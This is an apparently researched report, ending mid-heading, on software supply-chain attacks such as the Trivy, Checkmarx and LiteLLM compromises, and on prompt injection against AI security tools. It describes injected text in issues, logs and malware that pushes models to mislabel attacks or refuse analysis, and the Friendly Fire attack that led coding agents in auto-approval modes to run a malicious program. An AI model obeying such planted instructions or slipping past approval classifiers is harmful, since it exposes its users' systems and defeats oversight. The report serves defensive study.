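About two hours after the first request, the same account opened two issues in the repository for Datadog's main monitoring program. Cohen interprets them as decoys or reconnaissance. Hamsen and colleagues show that they contained prompt injections aimed at a Claude-based workflow that assigns new issues to teams. The attacker tried to make the model label every open issue and edit the file that lists who must review changes. The model refused both times, and Datadog concluded that the attacker could not have reached sensitive secrets or inserted code even if the model had complied.

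### CodeRabbit and a million repositories

A year earlier, human researchers had found a similar weakness with a much larger possible reach. CodeRabbit is a service that reviews pull requests with language models and also runs dozens of conventional tools that check code for errors. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how researchers at Kudelski Security noticed that one of these tools could load extra code if the submitted project's settings specified it. CodeRabbit normally ran such tools in a sandbox, but it ran this one without a sandbox on a production server that held the company's secrets.

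The researchers submitted a pull request to their own private repository, so the attack did not depend on a mistake by any CodeRabbit customer. Their code ran on CodeRabbit's server and obtained the private key that identified the service to GitHub. Customers had given CodeRabbit permission to read and change their code, and anyone with the key could use that permission.

CodeRabbit advertised that it reviewed one million repositories, and Amiet uses that figure for the key's possible reach. The figure is probably somewhat too high because, as Amiet notes, it likely includes repositories on sites other than GitHub. But more than 80,000 accounts and organisations had installed the GitHub version, and many had probably granted access to several repositories each. An attacker with the key could have copied private code or replaced the files that projects offer for download, causing a supply-chain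 compromise. The researchers tried the key on only a few installations, to confirm that it worked.

CodeRabbit's AI reviewer correctly warned of a critical security risk in the researchers' pull request. The service ran the code anyway, because nothing made its other tools wait for the reviewer's verdict.

Kudelski reported the flaw on 24 January 2025. CodeRabbit's chief executive writes in *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that staff disabled the tool within an hour, replaced the exposed credentials within three hours and moved the tool into the sandbox within twelve. The company found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw. It added automatic checks that stop staff from deploying any service outside the sandbox.

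### Known mistakes and attacks that needed an AI

Whenever an attacker's or researcher's code ran, the cause was a familiar kind of mistake. Trivy and awesome-go gave a stranger's code the project's credentials, which GitHub Security Lab had warned against five years earlier. Akri let anyone start a workflow that ran submitted code, and Datadog pasted a stranger's text into a command. CodeRabbit had a suitable sandbox but ran one tool outside it. A skilled person could have exploited any of these mistakes without a language model, as the researchers who exploited CodeRabbit did after reading its documentation.

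The attacks that required AI relied on the victim's AI tools. The false instructions at Ambient Code and Datadog could work only if a model read them, and the tampered Trivy extension depended on the developer's own coding assistants. None of these attacks is confirmed to have succeeded. An AI on the attacker's side may well have made it easier to find and test so many projects in a few days, but the published records don't show how long a person with ordinary scripts would have taken.

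GitHub has since made the best-known mistake harder to commit. In June 2026 it changed its standard tool for fetching code to refuse the most common unsafe requests under the privileged trigger (GitHub, 2026). It has also announced that public repositories will block the trigger unless their owners allow it (GitHub, *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). These defaults should protect many maintainers who never read the warnings, but they would not have protected Akri, where the attacker started the workflow by posting a comment.

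## Security scanners as a route into their users' systems

The February attack on Trivy mainly harmed the project itself. In March 2026, attackers who still had access to the project targeted the organisations that run the scanner by publishing versions of it that stole credentials. An organisation could lose its credentials without running a stranger's pull request, just by trusting that the tool and its updates were genuine.

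### How a pipeline fetches its scanner

A build pipeline usually starts each run on a clean machine, so it downloads its tools every time. On GitHub, many of these tools come as *actions*, ready-made steps that anyone can publish and any project can add to its workflow. Aqua Security publishes two for the Trivy scanner: trivy-action, which runs a scan, and setup-trivy, which installs Trivy.

Whoever writes the workflow chooses a version of the action, usually by its tag, a version label such as "0.34.0". The tag points to a copy of the code, and people who can change the project can usually point it to a different copy. Maintainers sometimes do this for good reasons, such as giving everyone who uses "version 2" the latest fixes. After a tag moves, every pipeline that relies on it downloads the new code on its next run, even though nobody has edited the workflow.

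A workflow can instead pin the code by specifying its commit hash, a long identifier calculated from the contents. Different code has a different hash, so an attacker cannot quietly substitute other code.

A scanner often needs only to read the code it checks. But unless the company separates scanning from publishing, a malicious scanner can also reach the pipeline's publishing tokens and cloud keys.

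### The malicious Trivy releases

At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on trivy-action, and all seven on setup-trivy, to code that stole credentials. They also used the project's release system to publish a malicious version of the scanner, Trivy 0.69.4, which reached users from 18:22. These figures come from GitHub's security advisory for Trivy's users, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026).

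Aqua Security writes that the Trivy team had contained the attack by about 20:38, but its own list of exposure times shows that users could still fetch the altered trivy-action until about 05:40 the next morning, almost 12 hours after the attack began. Scans still finished and gave the usual results, which could still be correct, so someone who looked only at the output would have seen nothing wrong.

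On 22 March the attackers used separately stolen credentials to publish two more malicious versions, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, as ready-to-run images on Docker Hub. The images stayed there for about ten hours. That evening the attackers also made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

The attackers still had access because Aqua had not replaced every credential exposed in February. The replacement took a few days, and Aqua did not cancel all the old credentials at once. GitHub's advisory suggests that the attackers could have used a still-valid token to read the new credentials as Aqua created them. This has not been established, but it shows why replacing credentials one at a time may fail against an intruder who still has access.

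Aqua attributes the attack to TeamPCP, partly because the malicious code contained the group's name. It acknowledges that the name could be a false trail, but finds the code similar to the group's earlier tools. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports that TeamPCP appeared in late 2025 and extorts money from its victims after planting malicious code in open-source software. Google analyst Austin Larsen told Krebs that the group is a loose community of skilled individuals with no single operator. Australian police, who charged two alleged members in August 2026, describe a "highly organised syndicate", according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026).

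### Who escaped the Trivy attack

Users who stayed on Trivy 0.69.3 or earlier avoided the malicious scanner. So did those who built Trivy from source or installed the standard package from Homebrew, a software installer for Macs, because the attackers never added their code to the project's main branch. Aqua found no sign that its commercial products were affected. Those products use a separate copy of Trivy that lags behind the public one and passes a security review before each update.

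Pinning trivy-action to a commit hash protected most users who did it, but not all. Versions from before 9 April 2025 loaded setup-trivy by its movable label, so a company that had pinned one of them would still have received the malicious installer if its pipeline ran during the four hours the installer was available.

The attackers changed every trivy-action label except 0.35.0, and Aqua gives two different reasons. One is that GitHub's "immutable releases" feature, which the project had turned on two weeks earlier, prevented the change. The other is that the attackers had built their malicious copies from that version's code, and changing the newest label might have drawn attention. If the second reason is right, the attackers never tested the protection on that label.

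Aqua also found that GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the labels the attackers had moved. The attackers may have locked the labels after altering them. The badge would then have been accurate but misleading, because the lock would have kept the labels pointing to the malicious code.

### From Trivy to Checkmarx and LiteLLM

The attackers used the stolen credentials to alter other companies' software. The security company Checkmarx makes KICS, an open-source scanner that checks the files describing a company's servers and cloud services for unsafe settings. Checkmarx (2026) believes that credentials stolen through Trivy gave the attackers access to its GitHub repositories on 19 March.

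On 23 March the attackers altered the KICS action and another Checkmarx action, ast-github-action, which starts scans on the company's commercial service. Pipelines could fetch the malicious code between 12:58 and 16:50 UTC. Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised* reports 35 altered labels on the KICS action and says the repository went offline shortly after a user reported the problem. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) says all 91 labels on ast-github-action were altered, though early reports had mentioned only one.

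Checkmarx told customers that the malicious releases did not replace versions already known to be safe. This is hard to reconcile with the counts from Wiz and Hartman, because moving a label replaces the old version for everyone who uses that label. Customers who had pinned a commit hash from before the attack could still rely on Checkmarx's assurance.

Checkmarx also had trouble shutting the attackers out. They copied data from its repositories on 30 March and published more malicious releases on 22 April, using credentials that had remained in a cache. On 9 May someone published an altered Checkmarx plugin for Jenkins, a program that runs build pipelines, and Checkmarx believes this too relied on access from March. It warned customers that its scans could not show whether they had been affected, because the scans check customers' code for flaws and the malicious software had run on the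 pipeline's machines.

On 24 March the attackers reached LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that connects a company's applications to more than 100 language models. LiteLLM's makers used Trivy to check it. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses in LiteLLM's pipeline. Its makers had not pinned Trivy to a version, every step ran in a shared environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers used one of those credentials to put two malicious versions on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, bypassing LiteLLM's release process.

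Hartman and Johnson (2026), in *When the Security Scanner Became the Weapon*, write that LiteLLM's pipeline ran the altered trivy-action. Dholakia and Jaff report that the pipeline ran on CircleCI, a competitor of GitHub's build service, so it more likely fetched a malicious copy of the scanner itself. If so, the relevant exposure periods for LiteLLM were the shorter ones for the scanner and its Docker images, rather than the 12 hours for trivy-action.

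Sources disagree about how long the LiteLLM packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites an independent count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the registry and published its figures later, so they are probably the best available. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time took whatever version was newest.

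Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because the image specifies exact versions of its components. The company's hosted service was also unaffected, as were people who stayed on an earlier version or installed from the source code.

| Altered software | What changed | When users could fetch it (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| trivy-action | 76 of 77 labels | 19 March 17:43 to 20 March 05:40 | About 12 hours |
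| setup-trivy | All 7 labels | 19 March 17:43 to 21:44 | About 4 hours |
| Trivy scanner | Version 0.69.4 | 19 March 18:22 to 21:42 | About 3 hours |
| Trivy Docker images | Versions 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March 15:43 to 23 March 01:40 | About 10 hours |
| KICS action | 35 labels | 23 March 12:58 to 16:50 | About 4 hours |
| Checkmarx's ast-github-action | 91 labels | 23 March 12:58 to 16:50 | About 4 hours |
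| LiteLLM | Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March, from 10:39 | About 2.5 hours (PyPI) or 40 minutes (LiteLLM) |

Estimates of the total damage measure different things. Hartman reported that by early April Mandiant knew of more than 1,000 affected cloud software environments across the whole campaign. Krebs cites a later analysis by the security firm CloudSEK, which found that the LiteLLM attack alone had collected secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. A stolen secret does not always lead to a break-in, so the number of organisations that suffered serious harm may be much lower than either figure.

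Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October 2026, although it had tightened its release process after March. The March attackers had bypassed its release pipeline, so a signature from the pipeline could have helped users tell a real release from a false one. That check would not have exposed the malicious version 1.107.0, which the pipeline built, signed and published on 21 October, according to LiteLLM (2026).

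### The European Commission breach

The European Commission ran one of the malicious versions of Trivy, which it had received through its normal software updates, and on 19 March the attackers used it to obtain a key to an Amazon cloud account behind the Commission's public websites on europa.eu, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the attackers got in through Trivy, based on the timing, the kind of credentials stolen and the Commission's use of an affected version.

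To avoid notice, the attackers created a new access key for an existing user, and they explored the account. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts on 24 March, five days after the theft. They informed CERT-EU the next day and shut off the stolen key. On 28 March ShinyHunters, a group that extorts money by threatening to publish data, released about 92 gigabytes of compressed files from the account. The files included names, email addresses and nearly 52,000 items related to outgoing email. Most of those items were automatic notifications, but some may contain messages sent by members of the public.

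The stolen key could have given access to other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers used it that way. They did not alter any websites or take them offline, and the Commission reported that its internal systems were unaffected.

CERT-EU says only that data from up to 71 clients of the web hosting service may be involved. Of these, 42 are internal clients of the Commission and at least 29 are other EU bodies. Secondary accounts often give the number of affected entities as 71, but counting the Commission once gives about 30 institutions.

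Sources also disagree on the dates. Rankiteo's *Trivy and European Commission* (2026) puts the first access on 10 March, which doesn't fit the Trivy explanation because the malicious versions did not exist until 19 March. It puts CERT-EU's disclosure on 27 March, which is the date of the Commission's own press release. CERT-EU's account must have appeared later, because it describes meetings that began on 31 March. Hartman dates it to 2 or 3 April.

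### Were the most diligent organisations the most exposed?

Hartman and Johnson, who teach at the security training organisation SANS Institute, argue that the "most diligent organizations", which scan every build, were the most exposed.

If an altered version label stays in place for 12 hours, as on trivy-action, a pipeline that uses the label and scans every six hours will certainly fetch the malicious code, probably twice. A pipeline that uses the same label but scans once a week, at a time unrelated to the attack, has about a 7% chance (12 hours out of 168) of running during the exposure. If a company has pinned the scanner and everything the scanner loads to versions it has verified, a pipeline that scans every six hours will fetch the same safe code each time, even during the attack.

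| Pipeline | Chance of fetching malicious code in a 12-hour exposure | Chance in a 3-hour exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Every six hours, movable label | 100% | 50% |
| Weekly, movable label | About 7% | About 2% |
| Every six hours, verified and pinned | 0% | 0% |

The SANS remark is therefore right about companies that rely on movable labels. Among them, scanning every six hours instead of weekly makes exposure 14 times as likely. But the company with the pinned scanner checks its code just as often and has no exposure. The risk depended on how often companies fetched unverified code, which they can reduce without scanning less. Weekly scanning would also be a poor defence because a newly discovered flaw in a company's own software might go unnoticed for up to seven days.

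Many real pipelines start whenever a programmer submits a change rather than at random times, and the Trivy attack began early on a Thursday afternoon, New York time. An American company that scanned every change could easily have run the malicious code many times before the end of the working day, while one that scanned only on Saturday nights would have missed it.

The table also doesn't show how much each company could lose. One run may be enough to copy every credential within reach, in which case a second run adds little to the loss. A pipeline that runs weekly with credentials for a company's whole cloud account may be a worse risk than one that runs often but holds no secrets.

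### SolarWinds and Codecov

Attackers had used trusted tools in this way before. In 2020, attackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, though the attackers broke into far fewer of their networks. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine signature, so checking the signature would not have helped, just as with LiteLLM in October 2026. The 2021 attack on Codecov was closer to the Trivy case. Codecov measures how much of a program its tests cover, and many customers ran its script in their build pipelines. An attacker altered the script to send out the pipelines' credentials. This continued for about two months, until a customer noticed that the script's hash did not match the published one. The malicious Trivy code lasted only hours, but the attackers still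 used it to reach the Commission, Checkmarx and LiteLLM.

### Did the attackers use AI?

The main public accounts of the March attacks, from Aqua Security, Checkmarx, LiteLLM, PyPI and CERT-EU, don't mention any use of AI by the attackers. This doesn't rule it out, because the investigators were mainly trying to establish what the attackers had taken and whether they still had access, and a language model that helped write malicious code would leave few traces in a victim's logs.

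GitHub's advisory treats the March attack as a continuation of the February one, but it is unclear how much AI contributed to the theft of Trivy's token in February.

The campaign's speed is also weak evidence. Hartman and Johnson write that by 20 March a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next, was using stolen tokens, and that it infected more than 66 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. The worm spread without further work by the attackers, but worms have existed for decades and do not require a language model.

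The clearest documented use of AI was by a defender. Callum McMahon, who reported the malicious LiteLLM release to PyPI, used Anthropic's Claude to confirm that the package was malicious and decide what to do next. Claude also suggested the address to report it to, according to Willison (2026) in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*.

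## Language models that judge logs, alerts and suspicious files

When Callum McMahon used Claude to confirm that a LiteLLM release was malicious, he relied on the fifth trust assumption, that the verdict reflects the evidence and not the attacker's wishes. An attacker can undermine that assumption through prompt injection, without exploiting a bug in the tool's code or stealing a credential.

### How models read hostile material

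Security teams use language models mainly to sort alerts, summarise logs and explain suspicious files. When sorting, the model labels each alert as, for example, "benign" or "malicious". VirusTotal, a public malware-checking service, has a tool that describes a file's code in plain language, and Microsoft offers similar analysis inside Defender. These tools can be valuable. AI triage caught a real intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

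A compiled program is usually too large for a model to read in full, so other software first extracts evidence such as readable text, version details and the names of the system functions the program calls. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) points out that the malware's writer partly controls this evidence. The writer can add text that the program never uses but that still reaches the model.

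Logs of hostile activity contain text the attacker wrote, such as the username typed in a failed login or the address in a web request. A request that attacks a website can therefore also carry a message to the model that later reads the log. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) describes another route, through the shared threat lists that security teams fetch automatically. Whoever submits an entry to a public list may also write its description, which could go unread until an alert matches the entry and the model receives the description.

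### An experiment with poisoned logs

An attacker can try to make the model produce a false verdict, a misleading summary or a harmful recommendation. A false verdict labels an attack benign. A misleading summary omits the attack or makes it sound routine, even if it contains no false label. A harmful recommendation, which may simply be to do nothing, helps the attacker if the defender follows it.

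In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, published in May 2026, two researchers tested all three outcomes on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. For each test condition, they generated 200 log entries, 120 recording attacks and 80 recording harmless activity. They injected text only into the attack entries, and the model judged the entries one at a time.

The injected text took four forms: direct orders to the model to disregard its instructions, messages falsely attributed to a person in authority, text formatted like a finished analysis, and text disguised as encoded data.

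The researchers tried each form with no defence and with three simple defences. The first marked every log field as untrusted data. The second also removed suspicious phrases before the model read the entry. The third marked the fields and restricted the model to a few fixed answers. The table shows how often the most successful form of text worked in each case.

| Defence | Benign label for an attack | Misleading summary | Advice to take no action |
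|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Fields marked as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked, suspicious phrases removed | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marked, fixed answers only | 33% | 38% | 20% |

False claims of authority were most effective at changing labels when there was no defence, and imitated formatting was most effective at distorting summaries. Direct orders never produced a benign label, but they distorted up to 15% of summaries. Text disguised as encoded data failed in all conditions, which suggests that the model rarely misjudged these attacks without outside influence.

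The researchers found that summaries distorted by imitated formatting almost always omitted the attack or downplayed it, rather than labelling it benign. A monitor that looked only for false labels would have missed nearly all of these summaries.

The researchers report that the average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. But these averages include the two forms of text that hardly ever worked, which a competent attacker would stop using. With only the best form for each task, the average falls from 68% to 30% with fixed answers, or to 26% with phrase removal. The difference between the two defences is within the margin of error, but both leave the attacker with a success rate more than twice as high as 11.8%.

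An intruder usually leaves more than one log entry. Someone who leaves ten stays hidden only if the model mislabels all ten. If each attempt had an independent 68% chance of success, the chance of all ten succeeding would be about 2%. The real chance is probably higher, because text that deceives the model once is likely to do so again. A model that summarizes a whole night's entries together could also miss all of them at once, but the researchers did not test such summaries.

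### Tests on more capable models

Results from GPT-4o mini are weak evidence about more capable models, and the researchers call their findings a snapshot. Such findings can date quickly. A simulated analyst that the researchers built from earlier published results predicted that direct orders would change 92% of labels when there was no defence, but the actual figure was zero.

In September 2026, Choi and colleagues published tests on three larger models. They added a false but coherent account of each malicious program's purpose, without changing what the program did. Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified 35 of 50 Windows programs as malicious, but after the change it classified 30 of those 35 as benign. Direct orders to the same model changed none of the 35 verdicts. Prompting the model to verify claims reduced the benign verdicts to 15.

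GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more resistant, but the false account still made them rate files as less severe and express less confidence, even when they kept the correct verdict. This could help an attacker if staff deal with the most severe alerts first.

Together, the two studies suggest that larger models also resist crude orders but vary widely in how well they resist a plausible falsehood. The 96% figure for summaries should not be applied to current models, because Choi and colleagues tested verdicts on files, and nobody appears to have repeated the log experiment on a frontier model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already in use by June 2025, so newer Gemini models may do better.

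### Malware that addresses AI analysts

Malware authors have tried prompt injection outside the laboratory. In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded an unfinished program to VirusTotal. Its author had named it Skynet and included text meant to make an AI model report no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the text failed in tests against OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which both continued their analysis.

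A year later, some attackers were trying to make AI models refuse to analyze a file instead of judging it safe. JFrog researcher David Cohen examined a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages, in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (2026). One file opened with text about weapons that had no effect on the program but was meant to trigger the safety filters around an AI model and stop the analysis before it reached the malicious code.

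JFrog tested the file on several models, and the trick worked on some. Claude's filter blocked the analysis in the chatbot, through the API and inside a coding agent. Gemini's filter blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and identified both the injected text and the hidden code.

In the blocked cases, JFrog's Cohen saw the models begin to describe the suspicious code before the filter replaced the answer with a refusal, so they had not been deceived. A scanner that treats the refusal as "nothing found" lets the malware through. If the scanner instead sends the file to a person or another tool, the attacker has gained little and may have drawn attention to the file.

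In June 2026, Tom's Hardware reported similar text in Hades, a campaign that mostly targets scientific computing and machine learning packages. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis that considers the method practical only against poorly designed systems that rely on a language model first. Conventional methods, such as searching for known patterns and watching what the program does, still work.

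Two groups with suspected links to governments have also used injected text. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac spyware containing 38 false system messages, many reporting technical failures, apparently to make an AI analyst abandon its work. SentinelLABS has "high confidence" that the spyware belongs to activity aligned with North Korea. It did not report testing whether the messages worked. VirusTotal's conventional scanners still did not detect the file a month after its upload, but the messages probably don't explain that, since they target language models.

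ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes another attempt to cause a refusal, through a comment in a malicious script. Markovic reported the case on 31 August in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026). In *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026), BugsToday links the script to UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, and notes that no model or security product defeated by the comment has been identified in public reports.

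By October there were enough cases that Fetterman (2026) described them as a class, "AI-analysis evasion", in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*. The reports are good evidence that attackers want to interfere with AI analysts, and JFrog's test shows that they sometimes can. However, none of these sources identifies an organisation that let malware in because of such text. The evidence for attacks through logs is even weaker. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) classifies a false benign verdict as something attackers have attempted, but treats suppressing alerts as a possible extension.

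### Two proposed defences

Developers can protect an AI analyst by training the model itself to resist injected text. *SecureCAI* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) adapts Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. The principles for security work include keeping an analyst's instructions separate from the material under analysis, and not letting that material change the threat assessment. The model also learns from pairs of good and bad answers, and further training makes known unsafe answers less likely. When testers find new attacks, the developers update the principles.

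The success rate of attacks fell from 80.4% on the original model to 4.3% after training. The original model had no safety training, which makes the improvement look larger. Standard Constitutional AI alone reduced the rate to 40.4%. The paper also reports 51,750 training pairs and 51,750 test attacks, so the model may have been tested on attacks it was trained on.

Ali and colleagues left four kinds of attack out of the training, and the 7.9% success rate of those attacks is a better guide. Even that rate may be too high for a tool that reads everything an attacker sends. At that rate, an attacker who needed only one success and could make ten independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding.

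With SecureCAI, accuracy on ordinary security work rose from 91.5% to 95.1%, but responses took about 23% longer. A filter that rejected unusual inputs lowered accuracy to 75.0%, because genuine security material often looks like an attack. Ali and colleagues don't name the model they started from, so it is hard to judge whether a stronger model would benefit as much.

Gazani and colleagues leave the model unchanged and put checks around it. They call the design *neurosymbolic* because it combines fixed rules with a language model. First, the rules shorten oversized log fields and replace known injection phrases with markers, while keeping other details of the event for investigators. The language model then checks the remaining alert for signs of manipulation before analysing it. Finally, it checks that its answer has the right format and recommends one of four approved actions: blocking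 a network address, deleting a file, stopping a process or doing nothing. Blocked attempts to manipulate the model appear on the security team's dashboard.

The researchers tested the design with Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, on 20 alerts containing injected text. The rules caught 3 and the model's checks caught 18, missing one attempt to misuse a tool and one attempt to override its instructions. With so few cases, the true detection rate of the model's checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

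The list of approved actions gives limited protection. It should stop the model from running arbitrary commands, but an attacker may only want the model to do nothing, which is on the list. Deleting a file is also on the list, and the final check doesn't confirm that the model chose the right file.

Gazani and colleagues say the rules add almost no delay, but they publish no speed measurements or false-alarm rate. Each alert needs extra model calls for the checks, so a busy security team would want both figures before adopting the design.

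### When a person or a program acts on the output

Suppose someone attacks an online shop and leaves injected text in its logs. If the text leads the model to label the alert benign, a program may close the alert automatically. Staff on duty may not help much, because they use the labels to decide what to read and will probably start with the alerts marked malicious. Human review is therefore weakest against a false benign verdict, unless staff also check a sample of the alerts the model dismissed.

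A misleading summary normally goes to a person, who can compare it with the original entries. But people use summaries to avoid reading every entry, and a report of a quiet night gives them little reason to check. If another program uses the summary to decide whether to wake the on-call manager, perhaps nobody will check it.

Consulting more tools doesn't necessarily expose an error. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined cases in which several analysis tools extract the same attacker-written text from a program. Each tool reports the text correctly, but the reports then look like independent evidence. In tests with three widely used tools, a rule that counted each report separately accepted all 32 false claims about what the programs did. A rule that grouped reports by origin rejected all 32 and still accepted all 32 true claims.

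The harm from a bad recommendation depends mostly on whether a person or a program acts on it. If a model recommends trusting an attacker's address, a person can ask why and refuse, but a program with permission to change the firewall could apply the advice in seconds. The attacker would then have compromised the tool, whereas causing a single false label is evasion. The risk is greater with agents that can run commands.

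Santos-Grueiro also measured how often two models proposed an unsafe action suggested by text planted in a program. They did so in 35 of 40 cases, and in none of the 40 matching cases without planted text. Presenting the program's contents strictly as data reduced the 35 cases to 15. A permission check outside the model then blocked all 15 and allowed all 40 legitimate requests. The 35 cases may overstate the problem in practice, because the planted text produced no unsafe proposals in his later test with real analysis tools.

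### How this differs from evading older classifiers

Attackers evaded automated classifiers long before language models. Older machine-learning scanners convert a file into numbers and score how closely it resembles known malware. Researchers showed that an attacker could lower this score without breaking the program by adding harmless content or changing unimportant bytes. Skynet also used the older method of checking for signs of a sandbox. In all these cases, as with language models, the attacker controls much of what the tool examines.

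An attacker can now leave the suspicious evidence visible and change how the tool interprets it. The altered files that misled Gemini also got past Windows Defender in 10 of the 39 cases that Defender had originally detected. Choi and colleagues attribute the Defender result to changes in the files' structure and the Gemini result to the false account of the files' purpose.

Language models can also make kinds of errors that older classifiers, which only return a score, cannot. A model that misjudges a malicious file can add a fluent explanation of why the file is harmless, which might persuade an analyst who would have questioned a bare score. Injected text can also cause the model to refuse the task or make a harmful recommendation.

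Such text can give attackers away, because harmless files rarely contain orders to an AI analyst. JFrog's Cohen therefore recommends treating an injection attempt as a warning sign whatever the model's verdict. A conventional rule can search for known examples without using a model. Detection works less well when the text gives a false account of a file's purpose, since genuine software contains similar descriptions. For those cases, Choi and colleagues recommend separating verified facts from claims the attacker could have written. For example, a valid digital signature from the supposed maker is much better evidence of a file's origin than a company name inside it.

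## AI agents that review untrusted code

A language model that only reads code can return a wrong verdict. If the model can also run commands, it may run the malicious program that its user wanted it to find. The attacker then gets remote code execution without exploiting a parser bug, because the model starts the program itself.

Running commands lets a review agent build the software and test whether a suspected flaw is real, which spares its user many false alarms. But the agent has to decide which commands are safe, partly by reading files that an attacker may have written. An attacker may not need to hide a malicious program if they can make it look like a normal part of the review.

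The possible damage depends on where the agent works and what it can reach.

| Where the agent works | Likely worst result if an attacker deceives it |
|---|---|
| It can read code but not run commands | A malicious library gets a clean report |
| It runs commands on an isolated machine without credentials | The same, and the attacker's code runs on that machine |
| It runs commands on a programmer's laptop | The attacker gets the programmer's files and passwords |
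| It runs commands in a build pipeline that publishes software | The attacker can alter software that other people install |

### Automatic approval

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can ask the user for approval before each risky action. Many users find this tedious, and both agents also have a mode that lets them do almost anything without asking. In spring 2026 both companies introduced a compromise, in which another model approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

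According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier in Claude Code's auto mode checks the agent's actions and tries to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The original announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might still allow some risky actions, for example when it knew too little about the user's systems.

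Codex's version, auto-review, runs the agent in a sandbox where it can edit the project's files and run commands, by default without network access. The agent needs approval only to go beyond those limits, and a separate reviewer agent decides whether to grant it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer never sees routine actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.

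In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 99.3% of artificial prompt injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. But testers found ways to mislead it, and OpenAI describes auto-review as "not a deterministic security guarantee".

### The Friendly Fire attack

On 8 July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, published an attack called Friendly Fire that works on both approval modes. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf gave each agent a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up map coordinates, and asked it in one sentence to perform security testing. They had added files that made a malicious program look like a normal part of the review. Both agents ran the program without asking the user.

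The attack worked on Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and on Codex with GPT-5.5. The researchers designed it for Sonnet 4.6 and did not need to change it for the others. In some runs, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 noticed something wrong with the added files but ran the program anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injections, neither model found any.

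A real attacker would first have to get such files into a library that somebody reviews. The attacker could break into the project, as happened to LiteLLM, or could be the project's own maintainer. In May 2026 the maintainer of a Java testing tool added a hidden instruction telling AI agents to delete code. Claude Code caught that cruder attempt, but some other agents did not.

Milanov and Khlaaf say they repeated Friendly Fire successfully "numerous times", but they don't give the number of attempts or a success rate. One success shows that the attack is possible, but not how often a company should expect it to work. Even ten successes in ten attempts would be consistent with a true rate of about 70%. An attacker who altered a popular library might not need a high rate. If 1,000 companies had agents review the library and the attack worked 5% of the time, about 50 would run the attacker's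 program.

The demonstration stopped once the program ran, so it did not test whether an attacker could gain more privileges or reach other machines. According to The Hacker News, there was no known use of the method in real attacks. The researchers also did not compare the agents with human reviewers, who sometimes run a project's own tools without examining them first.

The institute's account doesn't establish whether the program in the Codex test ran inside a sandbox. The Hacker News reports that it ran directly on the host machine without one, but according to OpenAI's documentation, Codex works inside a sandbox even in auto-review mode. If the program stayed inside the sandbox, the reviewer never examined it and the sandbox would have limited the damage. If it ran outside, the reviewer presumably approved it, which would be a more serious failure. Vaughan argues in *The Friendly Fire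 Exploit* that Codex's default block on network access would have stopped the program from sending out stolen data, but still advises against using auto-review on untrusted code.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how Aonan Guan and two Johns Hopkins University researchers used comments to hijack agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Anthropic's agent was built specifically for security review. The Hacker News also mentions an attack that used fake bug reports and succeeded 85% of the time against agents such as Claude Code and Cursor.

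### Replies and later changes

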